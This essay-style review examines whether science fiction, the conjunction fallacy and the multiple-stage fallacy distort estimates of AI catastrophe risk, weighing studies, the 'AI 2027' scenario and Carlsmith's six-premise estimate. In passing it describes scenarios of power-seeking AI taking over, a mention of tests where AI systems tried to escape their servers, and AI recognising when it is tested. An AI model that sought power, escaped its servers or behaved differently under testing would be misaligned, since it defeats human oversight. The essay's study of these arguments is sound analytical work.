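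The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction affects opinions about autonomous weapons, and described the results for Good Authority, a political science site. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about the weapons and about which science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered the questions about science fiction first, which reminded them of killer robots before they gave their opinions. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made a difference. Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially after the reminder. Young and Carpenter call the effect on these fans strong but give no figure for it. They think most of the public's opposition comes from legitimate worries about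 the weapons.

A reminder is a weak test because most of these people had presumably known about the Terminator for years, so the experiment can't show what they would have thought without the films. The fans' stronger opposition is also ambiguous, since people who are uneasy about machines may choose to watch more films about them. Their reaction to the reminder is better evidence, because the order of the questions was random.

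In March 2020, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI, with or without a sentence about its benefits or dangers (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 2021). In the frightening version, participants read that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Some participants also saw pictures of voice assistants, friendly robots, or menacing film AIs, including a Terminator. Participants then rated their support for AI from 0 to 4.

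The pictures alone had no significant effect and accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in support. The text mattered a little more. People who read only the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59, compared with 2.41 for those who read only the frightening one, though neither group differed significantly from people who read neither sentence. Support was lowest (2.22) among those who read the frightening sentence and saw the film villains, and highest (2.70) among those who read the hopeful sentence and saw the voice assistants. So a picture from a film may strengthen a message that agrees with it, but this combined effect was also small, accounting for about 1% of the variation.

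The same survey asked people what they thought of AI, in their own words. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) report in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* that 11% mentioned science fiction and 13% described AI as a source of dangers, including a takeover, lost jobs and lost privacy. People who watched more science fiction were no more likely to describe AI as dangerous. Among the 1,017 people whose answers the researchers could compare over roughly the next six months, watching science fiction didn't predict a change in support for AI either.

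The University of Delaware reported that 67% of frequent science-fiction viewers in this survey wanted more AI development, compared with 55% of people who never watched science fiction. But viewing no longer predicted support once Brewer and colleagues accounted for education, income, news habits and other differences. Fans who regularly followed technology news did become more favorable than non-viewers who followed it, while fans who often talked about technology became less favorable than fans who never did. These combinations of habits explained less than one percentage point of the variation in later attitudes, so they don't support strong conclusions.

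A whole film might have a stronger effect than a picture. The psychologist Markus Appel and colleagues showed some people a feature film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a different film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea afterward of what humanoid robots are. A clearer idea was associated with a stronger sense of connection to the robots, which predicted more willingness to use them. In this case, science fiction made a technology more welcome, though a film about a murderous robot might have had the opposite effect.

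Fiction can also change opinions other than the ones people worry about. *It’s the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not reduce trust in politics, although many had assumed they would.

The effect may also depend on how much people already know. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people wrote personal stories about distant policy risks with AI's help, and the risks then felt closer to them. This sense of closeness was associated with a larger difference in attitudes toward satellites than toward science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. If AI is similar, fiction had more influence when few people had used a chatbot than it has now.

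### Easy to imagine, hard to believe

Most of these studies measured how much people like a technology, but Pinker's charge is about probability. Someone can oppose AI because of lost jobs while thinking extinction impossible. Vicsek and Pinter came closer to testing the charge in *Envisioning AI futures* (2026). They interviewed 60 Budapest students in non-technical subjects, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked the students to imagine a very bad future and a very good one, however unlikely, and separately asked what they expected to happen.

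Fifty of the 60 participants brought up science fiction without prompting. When asked to describe a bad future, one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Another hadn't seen *The Terminator* but felt influenced by it. Over half found the bad future easier to talk about, and their good futures tended to be vague or modest, such as having robots that did the dishes. But most thought the disasters in films were unlikely to happen as shown or were 100 to 200 years away, and they thought the modest good futures were more achievable.

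If people simply judged the future that is easiest to imagine to be the most likely, the students would have expected the disasters. They didn't, but films may still have raised their estimates, which might otherwise have been even lower. Most thought the films exaggerated real problems, and only six called science fiction entirely unrealistic. Nobody can tell without a comparison group that hadn't grown up with such films. The students may also have wanted to sound sensible to the interviewer. By the second round of interviews, after ChatGPT had appeared, they were relying more on their own experience of AI and less on films.

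### Too frightening or too silly

Writers who worry about AI risk also complain about science fiction. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* quotes Emilia Javorsky, futures director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. She says that when the institute began to talk about the subject, "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". She objects that people then imagine a scheming machine, although real AI systems have no malice.

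Yudkowsky made the fullest version of this complaint in his essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He had coined the phrase in the title in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461. When he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing he heard was a reference to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He wrote, "The movie is not believed, but it is cognitively available." He noticed that people treated the films like history from some other planet rather than as prophecy. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the Terminator films.

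Yudkowsky argues that a story is a poor forecast even if its author is careful, because the author has to choose one course of events. A forecaster can say that a weapon will be a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%, but a novelist has to give the hero one weapon. Authors also choose events that are exciting. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots, but "it wouldn't be much fun to watch".

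A film can also make people consider a possibility they had no reason to pick out. Yudkowsky compares asking whether AIs will put us into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, to jumping to a "100-bit proposition". One bit of evidence halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so if you start with 2^100 possible futures, 98 bits leave four and two more leave one. Nearly all the evidence is needed to narrow the futures to four, and people who begin by debating *The Matrix* have skipped that step.

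Yudkowsky worried that films would make people think about robot armies and who would win, when the AI he feared would be too intelligent to fight. He had also suggested in his 2006 chapter that films in which somebody saves the world reassure people. Vicsek and Pinter raise the possibility that people dismiss real concerns about AI because they resemble film plots. Joe Carlsmith fits this pattern, since he laughed and asked about *I, Robot* when he first heard of AI risk. A few of Vicsek and Pinter's students had reacted against the films' gloom by becoming more positive about AI.

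Films could make people's estimates of AI risk too high, because they make a takeover easy to picture, or too low, because they make it seem silly or because the heroes always win. The evidence that films lower estimates is no better than the evidence that they raise them. It is mostly anecdotal, and Vicsek and Pinter didn't measure how often people dismiss a warning because it sounds like a film.

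An experiment could at least show which effect is stronger. You could show one group a film in which AI kills everyone, a second group a film in which humans defeat it, and a third a romantic comedy, then ask everyone for the probability of an AI catastrophe. But the results wouldn't show whether the films had made anyone's estimate less accurate. If the true risk was 10%, and the comedy group said 1% while the group that saw AI kill everyone said 5%, the frightening film would have made estimates more accurate.

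### Where an idea comes from

Yudkowsky once caught himself arguing from fiction. In a discussion of devices that connect brains to computers, somebody said that the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge didn't seem to expect them to increase intelligence much. They pointed to Tunç Blumenthal, a character in one of Vinge's novels who had the most advanced technology of anyone in the story but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware. Then he realized that he was defending a claim about real technology with facts about a fictional character. He concluded that the question has to be "argued in its own right".

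An idea from a novel can still have merit. An engineer may take up rocketry after reading about a trip to the moon, but whether her rocket flies depends on its design. Similarly, a researcher may first meet the idea of an AI takeover in a film and later believe it because of laboratory tests in which AI systems tried to escape their servers. Those tests may be weak evidence of an extinction risk, but a skeptic has to show why, and pointing to the film doesn't do that. If the researcher's argument is just as strong without any reference to fiction, she isn't generalizing from fictional evidence.

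Newport's remark that futurists have talked about self-improving AI since the 1960s is also little evidence for or against the idea. His doubt that scaling up language models will be enough is more useful, because people can check it against what the models do.

The origin of an idea matters more if fiction determined which dangers researchers studied. Each researcher might reason carefully about an AI takeover while nobody studied an equally likely disaster that was less suited to film. A skeptic can also turn Yudkowsky's point about *The Matrix* against him by asking what evidence singled out an AI catastrophe from all the other possible futures. Concerned writers can reply that a catastrophe is a much broader category than a plot, since humanity could lose control of AI in many ways, while keeping people in capsules is a detail of one very particular future.

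## The conjunction fallacy and arguments with many steps

Each detail added to a prediction gives it another way to be wrong, but detail can also make a prediction easier to believe. Some skeptics think this is why people find stories of AI catastrophe convincing. They attribute it to the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that it implies.

The fallacy breaks one of the simplest rules of probability. For any two events A and B,

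P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because A happens every time both happen. A robbery by a left-handed man can't be more likely than a robbery by a man.

### Linda, a colored die and Poland

Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined antinuclear demonstrations. They asked 88 undergraduates to rank eight statements about her by probability, and 89% ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". Yudkowsky, who reports the experiment in his 2006 chapter, suggests imagining 1,000 women. The feminist bank tellers among them can't outnumber all the bank tellers. The students seem to have judged by resemblance, and Linda sounds like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller.

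In another experiment, 125 students could win money. The experimenters had a die with four green faces and two red ones, which they would roll 20 times. Each student picked one of three sequences and would get $25 if it turned up somewhere in the rolls:

1. RGRRR
2. GRGRRR
3. GRRRRR

The second sequence has the largest share of green, so it most resembles the die, which is mostly green, and 65% of the students chose it. But it is the first sequence with a G in front, so any series of rolls that contains the second also contains the first. Starting from any given roll, the first has about a 0.8% chance of coming up (2/3 × (1/3)⁴) and the second about 0.5%.

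Professionals make the same mistake. At a forecasting congress, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of analysts how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations completely in 1983. A second group, asked about the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland, gave significantly higher probabilities. Johnson and colleagues (1993) found something similar among business students who were about to fly to Bangkok. On average, the students offered $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for insurance on both flights, and $7.44 for insurance on the entire trip.

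### Did the subjects misread the question?

In August 2006 Yudkowsky posted his section on the fallacy to SL4, a mailing list about future technology. One reader objected that the students had probably understood the question better than the psychologists (Loosemore 2006, *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*). If somebody asks whether Linda is a feminist bank teller or a bank teller, you naturally take the second option to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, because someone who meant anything else would normally say so. On that reading, the students' ranking is sensible.

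Yudkowsky's chapter answers this objection with the die experiment. A student is unlikely to read RGRRR as "RGRRR without a green before it", and the students who chose the longer sequence reduced their own chance of winning $25. Misreading may still account for some of the 89%.

That explanation can't account for the results with separate groups, because neither group saw the other's question. Loosemore had a different explanation for one of these results, in which students gave a higher probability to a California earthquake causing a flood that drowned over 1,000 people than other students gave to such a flood anywhere in North America. He suggested, as an untested possibility, that the second group never thought of earthquakes, while the first assumed that an earthquake could cause a flood and estimated only the chance of a deadly earthquake.

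If he is right, the students still made a mistake, but perhaps a different one. The experiment shows that the two groups' estimates are inconsistent, but not whether the estimate for the detailed story was too high or the one for the plain story was too low. Someone who raises their estimate of AI catastrophe after reading a vivid scenario may have been misled by the detail, or may have noticed a danger they had overlooked.

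Loosemore also objected to using the fallacy against forecasters, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who list several trends without claiming that all of them must continue. He agreed that the charge is fair when a forecast needs every part to come true and the forecaster has multiplied the probabilities wrongly.

### "AI 2027" as a story

Critics most often attack "AI 2027" in this way, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it develops a series of AI systems, from Agent-1, which is very good at helping with AI research, to Agent-5, which is far beyond any human genius. In the darker of the two endings, by 2035, data centers and laboratories cover the Earth and humanity survives only as stored genomes and brain scans. Bioengineered creatures, related to humans as corgis are to wolves, sit in offices and approve of everything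 the AI does.

In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the AI 2027 scenario a work of fiction. He says it reminds him of the Linda experiment, because people love vivid stories and are bad at estimating probabilities from them. He then supposes that the dark ending requires eight unlikely events, gives each a 5% chance and treats them as independent "for simplicity". This gives a probability of 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion, and he concludes that he is far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

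This calculation depends almost entirely on the simplification. The main idea of the scenario is that an AI that is very good at AI research would make the next breakthrough more likely. If the first step has a 5% chance, and each later step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all the steps happening is 0.04%, which is still small but ten million times Marcus's figure.

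Even a correct total would apply only to this exact story. *Most Questionable Details in ‘AI 2027’*, a mostly friendly list of objections, notes that the scenario's authors don't claim it is the most likely future. Marcus also conflates two kinds of failure. He says that if one step is late, everything after it is delayed, and elsewhere that if one step never happens, the whole scenario fails. A late step does much less to remove the danger than one that never happens. The NESS (2026), a skeptics' blog, calls the timeline a small criticism and asks whether adding 20 years would make readers feel much better.

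Marcus is more convincing when he discusses particular steps. The scenario's Agent-2 improves every day by training on data that other copies of it produce. Marcus points out that this works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but that nobody knows how to produce reliable data about something like a drone war between India and Pakistan. Anyone who thinks Agent-2 is plausible has to answer this objection. Marcus also thinks people are too passive about AI risk, and he wants a large international research effort on safety.

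The scenario is detailed for a reason. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt quotes Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, as saying the team wanted it to be concrete enough for people to call it wrong and write their own, which Lunt did. But the same detail that leads some readers to check each step can simply frighten others. An easy experiment could test whether the frightened readers commit the conjunction fallacy. Researchers could ask half of a sample how likely it is that AI will replace humanity by 2035, and the other half how likely the dark ending is, including details such as the offices. Higher estimates from the second half would support Marcus, who cites no test of this kind.

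Vivid scenarios can also distort plans. Yudkowsky's chapter cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained that the US government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism while taking money from emergency services that could help in any disaster. A government that prepared only for the OpenBrain scenario would make the same mistake.

### Does the case need every link?

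El Louadi presents the whole argument for AI risk as a chain of three claims: AI will improve itself in a runaway loop, the loop will produce superintelligence, and the superintelligence will have lethal goals. In his account, "AI 2027" and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both depend on all three. He argues that the evidence from 2023 to 2025 supports none of them, but he doesn't accuse anyone of combining their probabilities badly.

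He disputes the first link by reporting that research spending rose from $52 billion a year to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This is weak evidence of diminishing returns, because gains have to shrink as scores approach the 100% maximum. His better argument is that humans, not AI models, came up with every major new design of those years.

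But the case for concern may not need the first link. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that millions of AIs of roughly human ability, controlling much of the economy and many weapons, could threaten humanity without superintelligence. If so, El Louadi has ruled out only one route to disaster. The case depends more on his third link. If advanced AI systems reliably end up with harmless goals, little of the case remains except the danger that people will misuse them.

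Few critics name the conjunction fallacy. Marcus refers to the Linda problem, while Cegłowski and Shermer complain of long chains of reasoning without using the term. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog uses it in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but for the slightly different error of failing to multiply all the probabilities that an argument needs. That error is a matter of degree, whereas the students Tversky and Kahneman tested made a logical mistake by judging a conjunction more probable than one of its parts. None of these critics shows that a writer concerned about AI risk has made that logical mistake.

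### Many ways to fail

Writers concerned about AI risk reply that a catastrophe can happen in many ways, so its probability is that of a disjunction ("A or B or C"), not a conjunction. In his chapter, Yudkowsky makes this point about human extinction in general, and gives evidence that people tend to overestimate the probability of conjunctions and underestimate that of disjunctions. If seven independent events each have a 90% chance, all of them will happen only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). If each has a 10% chance, at least one will happen 52% of the time (1 − 0.9⁷).

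So the same research gives reason both to doubt long chains and to avoid underestimating a danger with many causes. But the 52% figure also assumes that the seven events are independent. If a single cause makes them all happen together, the chance of at least one is only 10%, and if no two can happen together, it is 70%. Someone who lists seven routes to an AI catastrophe therefore has to say how much they depend on one another.

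The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses the argument to support one step, that AI capable of scientific work could quickly outperform humans. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) claims that speed, mathematical ability or any of several other advantages would be enough. This makes that step more likely, but it doesn't help with the others, such as whether the AI would want anything that would kill us.

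Reassurances can be conjunctions as well. Yudkowsky's example is a promise that nanotechnology will be safe because a UN commission will develop it first, keep it from spreading until a perfect defense exists, and go on doing so forever. Someone might similarly say there is no need to worry about AI because companies will test every system, the tests will catch any dangerous one, the company will hold it back, and its competitors will do the same. If each of these has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 66%. If one fails, other safeguards may still prevent extinction, but the reassurance is much weaker than it sounds.

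In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares of MIRI, writing as So8res (2022), applies this to survival. He lists more than a dozen things that have to go right, from solving the technical problem to stopping a company's staff from leaking the technology, and puts the chance of ruin above 90%. He grants that the items aren't independent, and says they are linked by humanity's general competence, of which he thinks poorly after watching the US government handle COVID testing. He says that adding more problems to the list can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence.

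This is a fair concession, but it means the long list matters less than it seems to, because most of his estimate rests on one pessimistic judgment. A commenter also pointed out that the list omits the possibility that we survive because an early rogue AI tries to defeat us and fails.

Cappelen and colleagues divide up the future in the opposite way. They give four "survival stories": the technology stalls, humanity bans it, powerful AI has goals that lead it to leave us alone, or we reliably catch and disable any AI that threatens us. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each story has a 50% chance of coming true once the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction over the next few thousand years is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is one in 10,000.

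Soares treats survival as the conjunction, whereas this account treats destruction as the conjunction. Neither is a logical mistake, because "not (A and B)" means the same as "not A, or not B", so anyone can describe the same future in either form. Skeptics and concerned writers therefore can't win the argument just by pointing out that the other side's story has many steps. They have to examine whether each step is necessary and how likely it is once the earlier ones have happened.

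### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that breaking an event into steps often produces a probability estimate that is much too low. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example, in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

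*Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, by the blogger jefftk, reproduces Yudkowsky's original wording, which puts one part of his explanation "first and foremost": the probability of a later stage has to assume that every earlier stage has already happened. A Trump who had won four stages was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver was imagining in August. Even people who know this rule find it hard to adjust their estimates enough for a world they are only imagining. They also overlook ways around a stage. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, which never took place because Trump already had enough delegates. People also prefer to give moderate probabilities, so anyone who adds enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

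The effect can be large. Suppose a catastrophe needs six steps and each has a 60% chance. The table shows how the probability of the catastrophe depends on how likely the later steps are once the first has occurred.

| Chance of each later step, given the earlier ones | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, as if the steps were independent | 0.6⁶ | 4.7% |
| 90%, because the first makes the others likelier | 0.6 × 0.9⁵ | 35% |
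| 40%, because the first makes the others less likely | 0.6 × 0.4⁵ | 0.6% |

Most of Yudkowsky's examples fit the second row, but the third is also possible. A candidate who wins one primary usually gains momentum, but an airline may ground its planes after a crash. If an AI system caused a serious disaster, governments might react strongly enough to make the next one less likely.

Yudkowsky goes too far when he calls the method "doomed" and says nobody should use it. Multiplying the probability of each step, given the steps before it, is always a correct way to calculate the probability that all of them happen. The errors come from bad estimates and from leaving out other routes to the same outcome, and someone who guesses the total directly can make both mistakes without anybody noticing. One famous failure also doesn't show how often the method fails.

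### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known multi-step estimate of AI risk is the 5% in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The paper sets out six premises about the years up to 2070 and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
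| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that seeks power but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and tried to guard against it. He redid the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had made his numbers agree. He also treated the total as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and said he would add a percentage point or two to account for this. When he used his lowest and highest plausible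 figures, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to over 10%. Becoming certain of the first premise couldn't alone explain the increase, because the probabilities of the other five multiply to only 7.9%. On these figures, he must also have become more worried about at least one later step, or about routes that the six premises don't cover. Soares had called the original 5% much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

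Yudkowsky would have predicted the rise, but one person's change of mind is weak evidence for a general rule. Carlsmith had doubts in the other direction too. The whole picture struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed it with were already worried.

His figures also show that a later step can be less likely than the one before it, so one can't assume that each disaster makes the next more likely. He put the chance of a trillion dollars of damage at 65%, but the chance that such damage would grow into a permanent loss of power at only 40%, partly because the world might "get its act together" after such a shock.

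### Arguing about the steps

Bentham's Bulldog used the same method in reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training makes them safe enough, 70% that better methods work if ordinary training fails, 60% that we see the danger and shut the agents down if those methods also fail, and 20% that the agents couldn't defeat us anyway. The chance that none of these holds is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. He considered this alarmingly high, so reasoning in steps hadn't made him complacent. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had avoided it by assuming at each step that the earlier safeguards had failed.

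Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, doubts that Bentham's Bulldog assumed it thoroughly enough. If ordinary training, the second safeguard, has failed, the problem is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, so he should also be less hopeful about the better methods that make up the third. Cutting their chance of success from 70% to 40% would double the total, to 5.2%. Harms also objects to giving a step a moderate probability just because one knows little about it. Putting the chance of surviving superintelligence at 99% for each of the next hundred years, only because 99% sounds reasonable, implies a 63% chance of extinction over the century.

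This is the most useful of the six charges because anyone who makes it carefully has to say which step is weak. Accusing someone of normalcy bias or of being swayed by science fiction doesn't identify a particular claim for them to defend. A critic of Carlsmith's argument might say that his third premise deserves 10% rather than 40%, which would cut his total by three quarters, and researchers could then look for evidence on that step alone. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking (2023)* takes a similar approach. It breaks a similar argument into separate claims, such as whether AI systems will know when people are testing them, and matches those claims to Carlsmith's premises.

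Harms thinks the central disagreement with Bentham's Bulldog is about existing AI systems. Bentham's Bulldog takes the systems' mostly friendly behavior as a sign that training works, while Harms thinks they look friendly because they are still too weak to do much damage.

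## How well the catalogues describe either camp

Concerned writers and skeptics draw on the same catalogue of human error, and each camp mostly applies it to the other. A historian writing in 2100 will also be tempted to apply it selectively, because she will know how things turned out. She may attribute the skeptics' views to normalcy bias if AI has caused a catastrophe, or the concerned writers' views to the influence of films if it hasn't, and write that the other camp followed the evidence. She would then be choosing which camp's beliefs to explain psychologically based on an outcome that can't have influenced what anyone believed in the 2020s.

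### The same standard for both

The sociologist David Bloor proposed a rule against this in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). Under this rule, known as the symmetry principle, historians should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* lists it among Bloor's four rules for the study of knowledge. Under the other three, historians should look for the causes of beliefs, explain true and rational beliefs as well as false and irrational ones, and apply their methods to their own beliefs.

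The same kinds of causes can still produce different beliefs. If two programmers had different friends, trust in those friends might explain why one came to fear AI and the other to laugh at that fear. The rule forbids explaining the first belief by friendship and the second by good judgment before looking into either.

A strict rule against distinguishing good evidence from other causes of belief is hard to follow. Seeing good evidence seems to be a different kind of cause from seeing a frightening film, and a historian who could never mention the difference would struggle to explain why people believe one thing and not another. A weaker rule is enough here. It lets the historian conclude that one camp reasoned better, provided she bases this on what people read, wrote and did, and requires equally good evidence about both camps.

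By that standard, the accusations are about equally weak. PauseAI's evidence that skeptics have normalcy bias is that their disbelief resembles disbelief in tornado warnings. Pinker's evidence that availability bias inflates experts' estimates is a footnote to pages about terrorism. Anyone who finds only one of these convincing is probably judging them by whether they agree with the conclusion.

### Two hundred explanations

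Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), cognitive scientists at Carleton University in Canada, extended Yudkowsky's list of ten headings in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*. They report over 200 identified biases and complain that the same bias goes by several names, that nobody is sure which mental processes produce which biases, and that there is no scientific way to group them. Behavioral Scientist's *There Is More to Behavioral Economics Than Biases and Fallacies* adds that researchers have no common guidance on how broadly to define a bias.

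A list this long will include a bias that seems to fit almost anyone. If each of 200 biases had a 2% chance of seeming to fit a given person by coincidence, independently of the others, at least one would seem to fit 98% of people (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). Many of the 200 overlap, but even with 50 independent ones, at least one would seem to fit 64% of people.

Some of the biases can also account for opposite beliefs. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest that people may think AI more dangerous just after watching a film about killer robots, and less dangerous after one about wonderful AI. Repeated headlines about extinction could make people too worried, while repeated advertisements for thoroughly tested products could make them too relaxed. Since nobody remembers humanity going extinct, availability bias might also lead people to underestimate that risk. People also tend to remember the first and last items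 in a series best, so a person's opinion of AI might come from the first thing they heard about it or from the most recent.

This is fine in a paper meant to help people avoid mistakes, because they need to know that a bias can push their estimates in either direction. But that fact doesn't explain why a particular estimate is high or low. If availability is as likely to push an estimate of AI risk up as down, learning that an estimate is low rather than high gives no reason to think that availability was involved.

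A better explanation would specify in advance which experience changes an estimate, and in which direction. If 30 out of 100 people put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10% after watching a comedy, and 60 out of 100 did so after watching a film about killer robots, the effect would be large. But if the robot film lowered nobody's estimate, 30 of its 60 worried viewers would have been worried anyway, so there would still be only a 50% chance that the film explained why any one of the 60 was worried.

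Roy-Stang and Davies propose studies that could test their predictions about the biases. In one, researchers would ask people to recall their first and latest encounters with the idea of advanced AI, and some in between, and to rate each as positive or negative. The explanation would fail if the first and latest ratings predicted people's present views no better than the ones in between. That makes the study a real test, though people may recall their first encounter as frightening because they are frightened now.

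### Biases that weren't there

Some entries may not belong in the catalogue. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer accuses other researchers of a "bias bias", the tendency to see systematic biases when there is "only unsystematic error or no verifiable error at all". He thinks people's intuitions about chance are mostly good.

His most striking example is the hot hand. Basketball players and coaches believe that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next. In 1985 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich and colleagues had 26 players take 100 shots each. They found that, for all but one, hits were no more common than misses after three hits in a row, and they concluded that the hot hand was an illusion.

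They had made a mistake about what chance alone would produce. Take a player who always has a 50% chance of making a shot, and let him shoot four times. There are 16 equally likely sequences of hits (H) and misses (M). In six of them, at least one shot comes straight after two hits:

| Sequence | Share of hits among shots that follow two hits |
|---|---|
| HHHH | 100% |
| HHHM | 50% |
| HHMH | 0% |
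| HHMM | 0% |
| MHHH | 100% |
| MHHM | 0% |
| Average | 42% |

The average is only 42%, even though every shot had a 50% chance. The gap shrinks only in much longer series and remains even after 100 shots, so a player who hits half his shots after a streak is doing better than chance predicts. When the economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo reanalyzed the original data, they found that a hot hand raised players' success by about 11 percentage points. Coaches were told for decades that the hot hand was a cognitive illusion, but they were probably right to believe in it.

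Gigerenzer makes a similar objection to the study in which students estimated deaths from different causes. This study bears more directly on AI because it is standard evidence that people exaggerate rare dangers. Random error in the estimates can make people seem to exaggerate those dangers even if they have no such bias. Very tall fathers have sons who are shorter than they are, on average, but this does not mean the population is shrinking, because very tall sons also have shorter fathers on average. Hertwig and colleagues repeated the deaths study in 2005, and Gigerenzer reports that the apparent bias in their data reverses if one groups the causes by estimated deaths instead of actual deaths. Causes that people thought killed between 10 and 100 Americans a year actually killed about 50 to 500, so people seemed to underestimate rare dangers. This weakens the claim that people generally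 exaggerate them.

Most people think that two heads followed by a tail (HHT) are more likely to turn up in a series of coin flips than three heads (HHH). Psychologists called this a fallacy, because any three particular flips are equally likely to give either. But in a series of four flips, HHT appears in 4 of the 16 possible outcomes and HHH in only 3. Other experiments survive this kind of criticism. In Tversky and Kahneman's die experiment, the students who bet on the longer sequence were wrong, because the shorter one was more likely.

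Gigerenzer also disputes that biases are hard to cure. College students took a two-hour course on using counts of people instead of percentages. Their share of correct answers to one type of probability problem rose from 10% to 90%, and it was still 90% three months later. Errors that untrained students make may therefore be less common among people who work with probabilities, as many in both camps do. But learning to do a calculation doesn't guarantee that people will act on it, as Coleman's subjects showed.

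People who attribute beliefs about AI to bias have the most difficulty with Gigerenzer's definition. Nobody can verify that an estimate of the chance of extinction is wrong, so a critic who calls the estimate biased needs evidence about how the person arrived at it.

### Opponents as witnesses

People can also have something to gain from finding bias in others. In 1994 an Alaskan jury awarded $5.3 billion to fishermen and others harmed by the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Gigerenzer reports that Exxon quietly funded experiments on mock juries and then argued in its appeal that jurors are generally incapable of the task the law gives them. Most people who attribute their opponents' views to bias have far less at stake, but they are still unreliable judges of it because of the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself.

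Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), asked 24 Stanford students how strongly they showed eight biases, and how strongly the average American did. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. In case the students thought that people at Stanford were cleverer than most, the researchers asked another 30 to compare themselves with their own classmates. The gap narrowed to 5.05 against 5.85. It vanished for faults that people easily notice in themselves, such as putting off work.

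In another of their experiments, the participants actually disagreed. Twenty pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence, and the researchers told one randomly chosen student in each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score rated the test as more valid than their partner did. The researchers then described this bias to the students and showed them both ratings. Students in these 15 pairs thought their partner's score had influenced the partner's opinion (4.30 out of 7) more than their own score had influenced theirs (3.57). When asked whether each rating showed a "self-protective" tendency, they again gave their partners higher figures, but the difference was not statistically significant.

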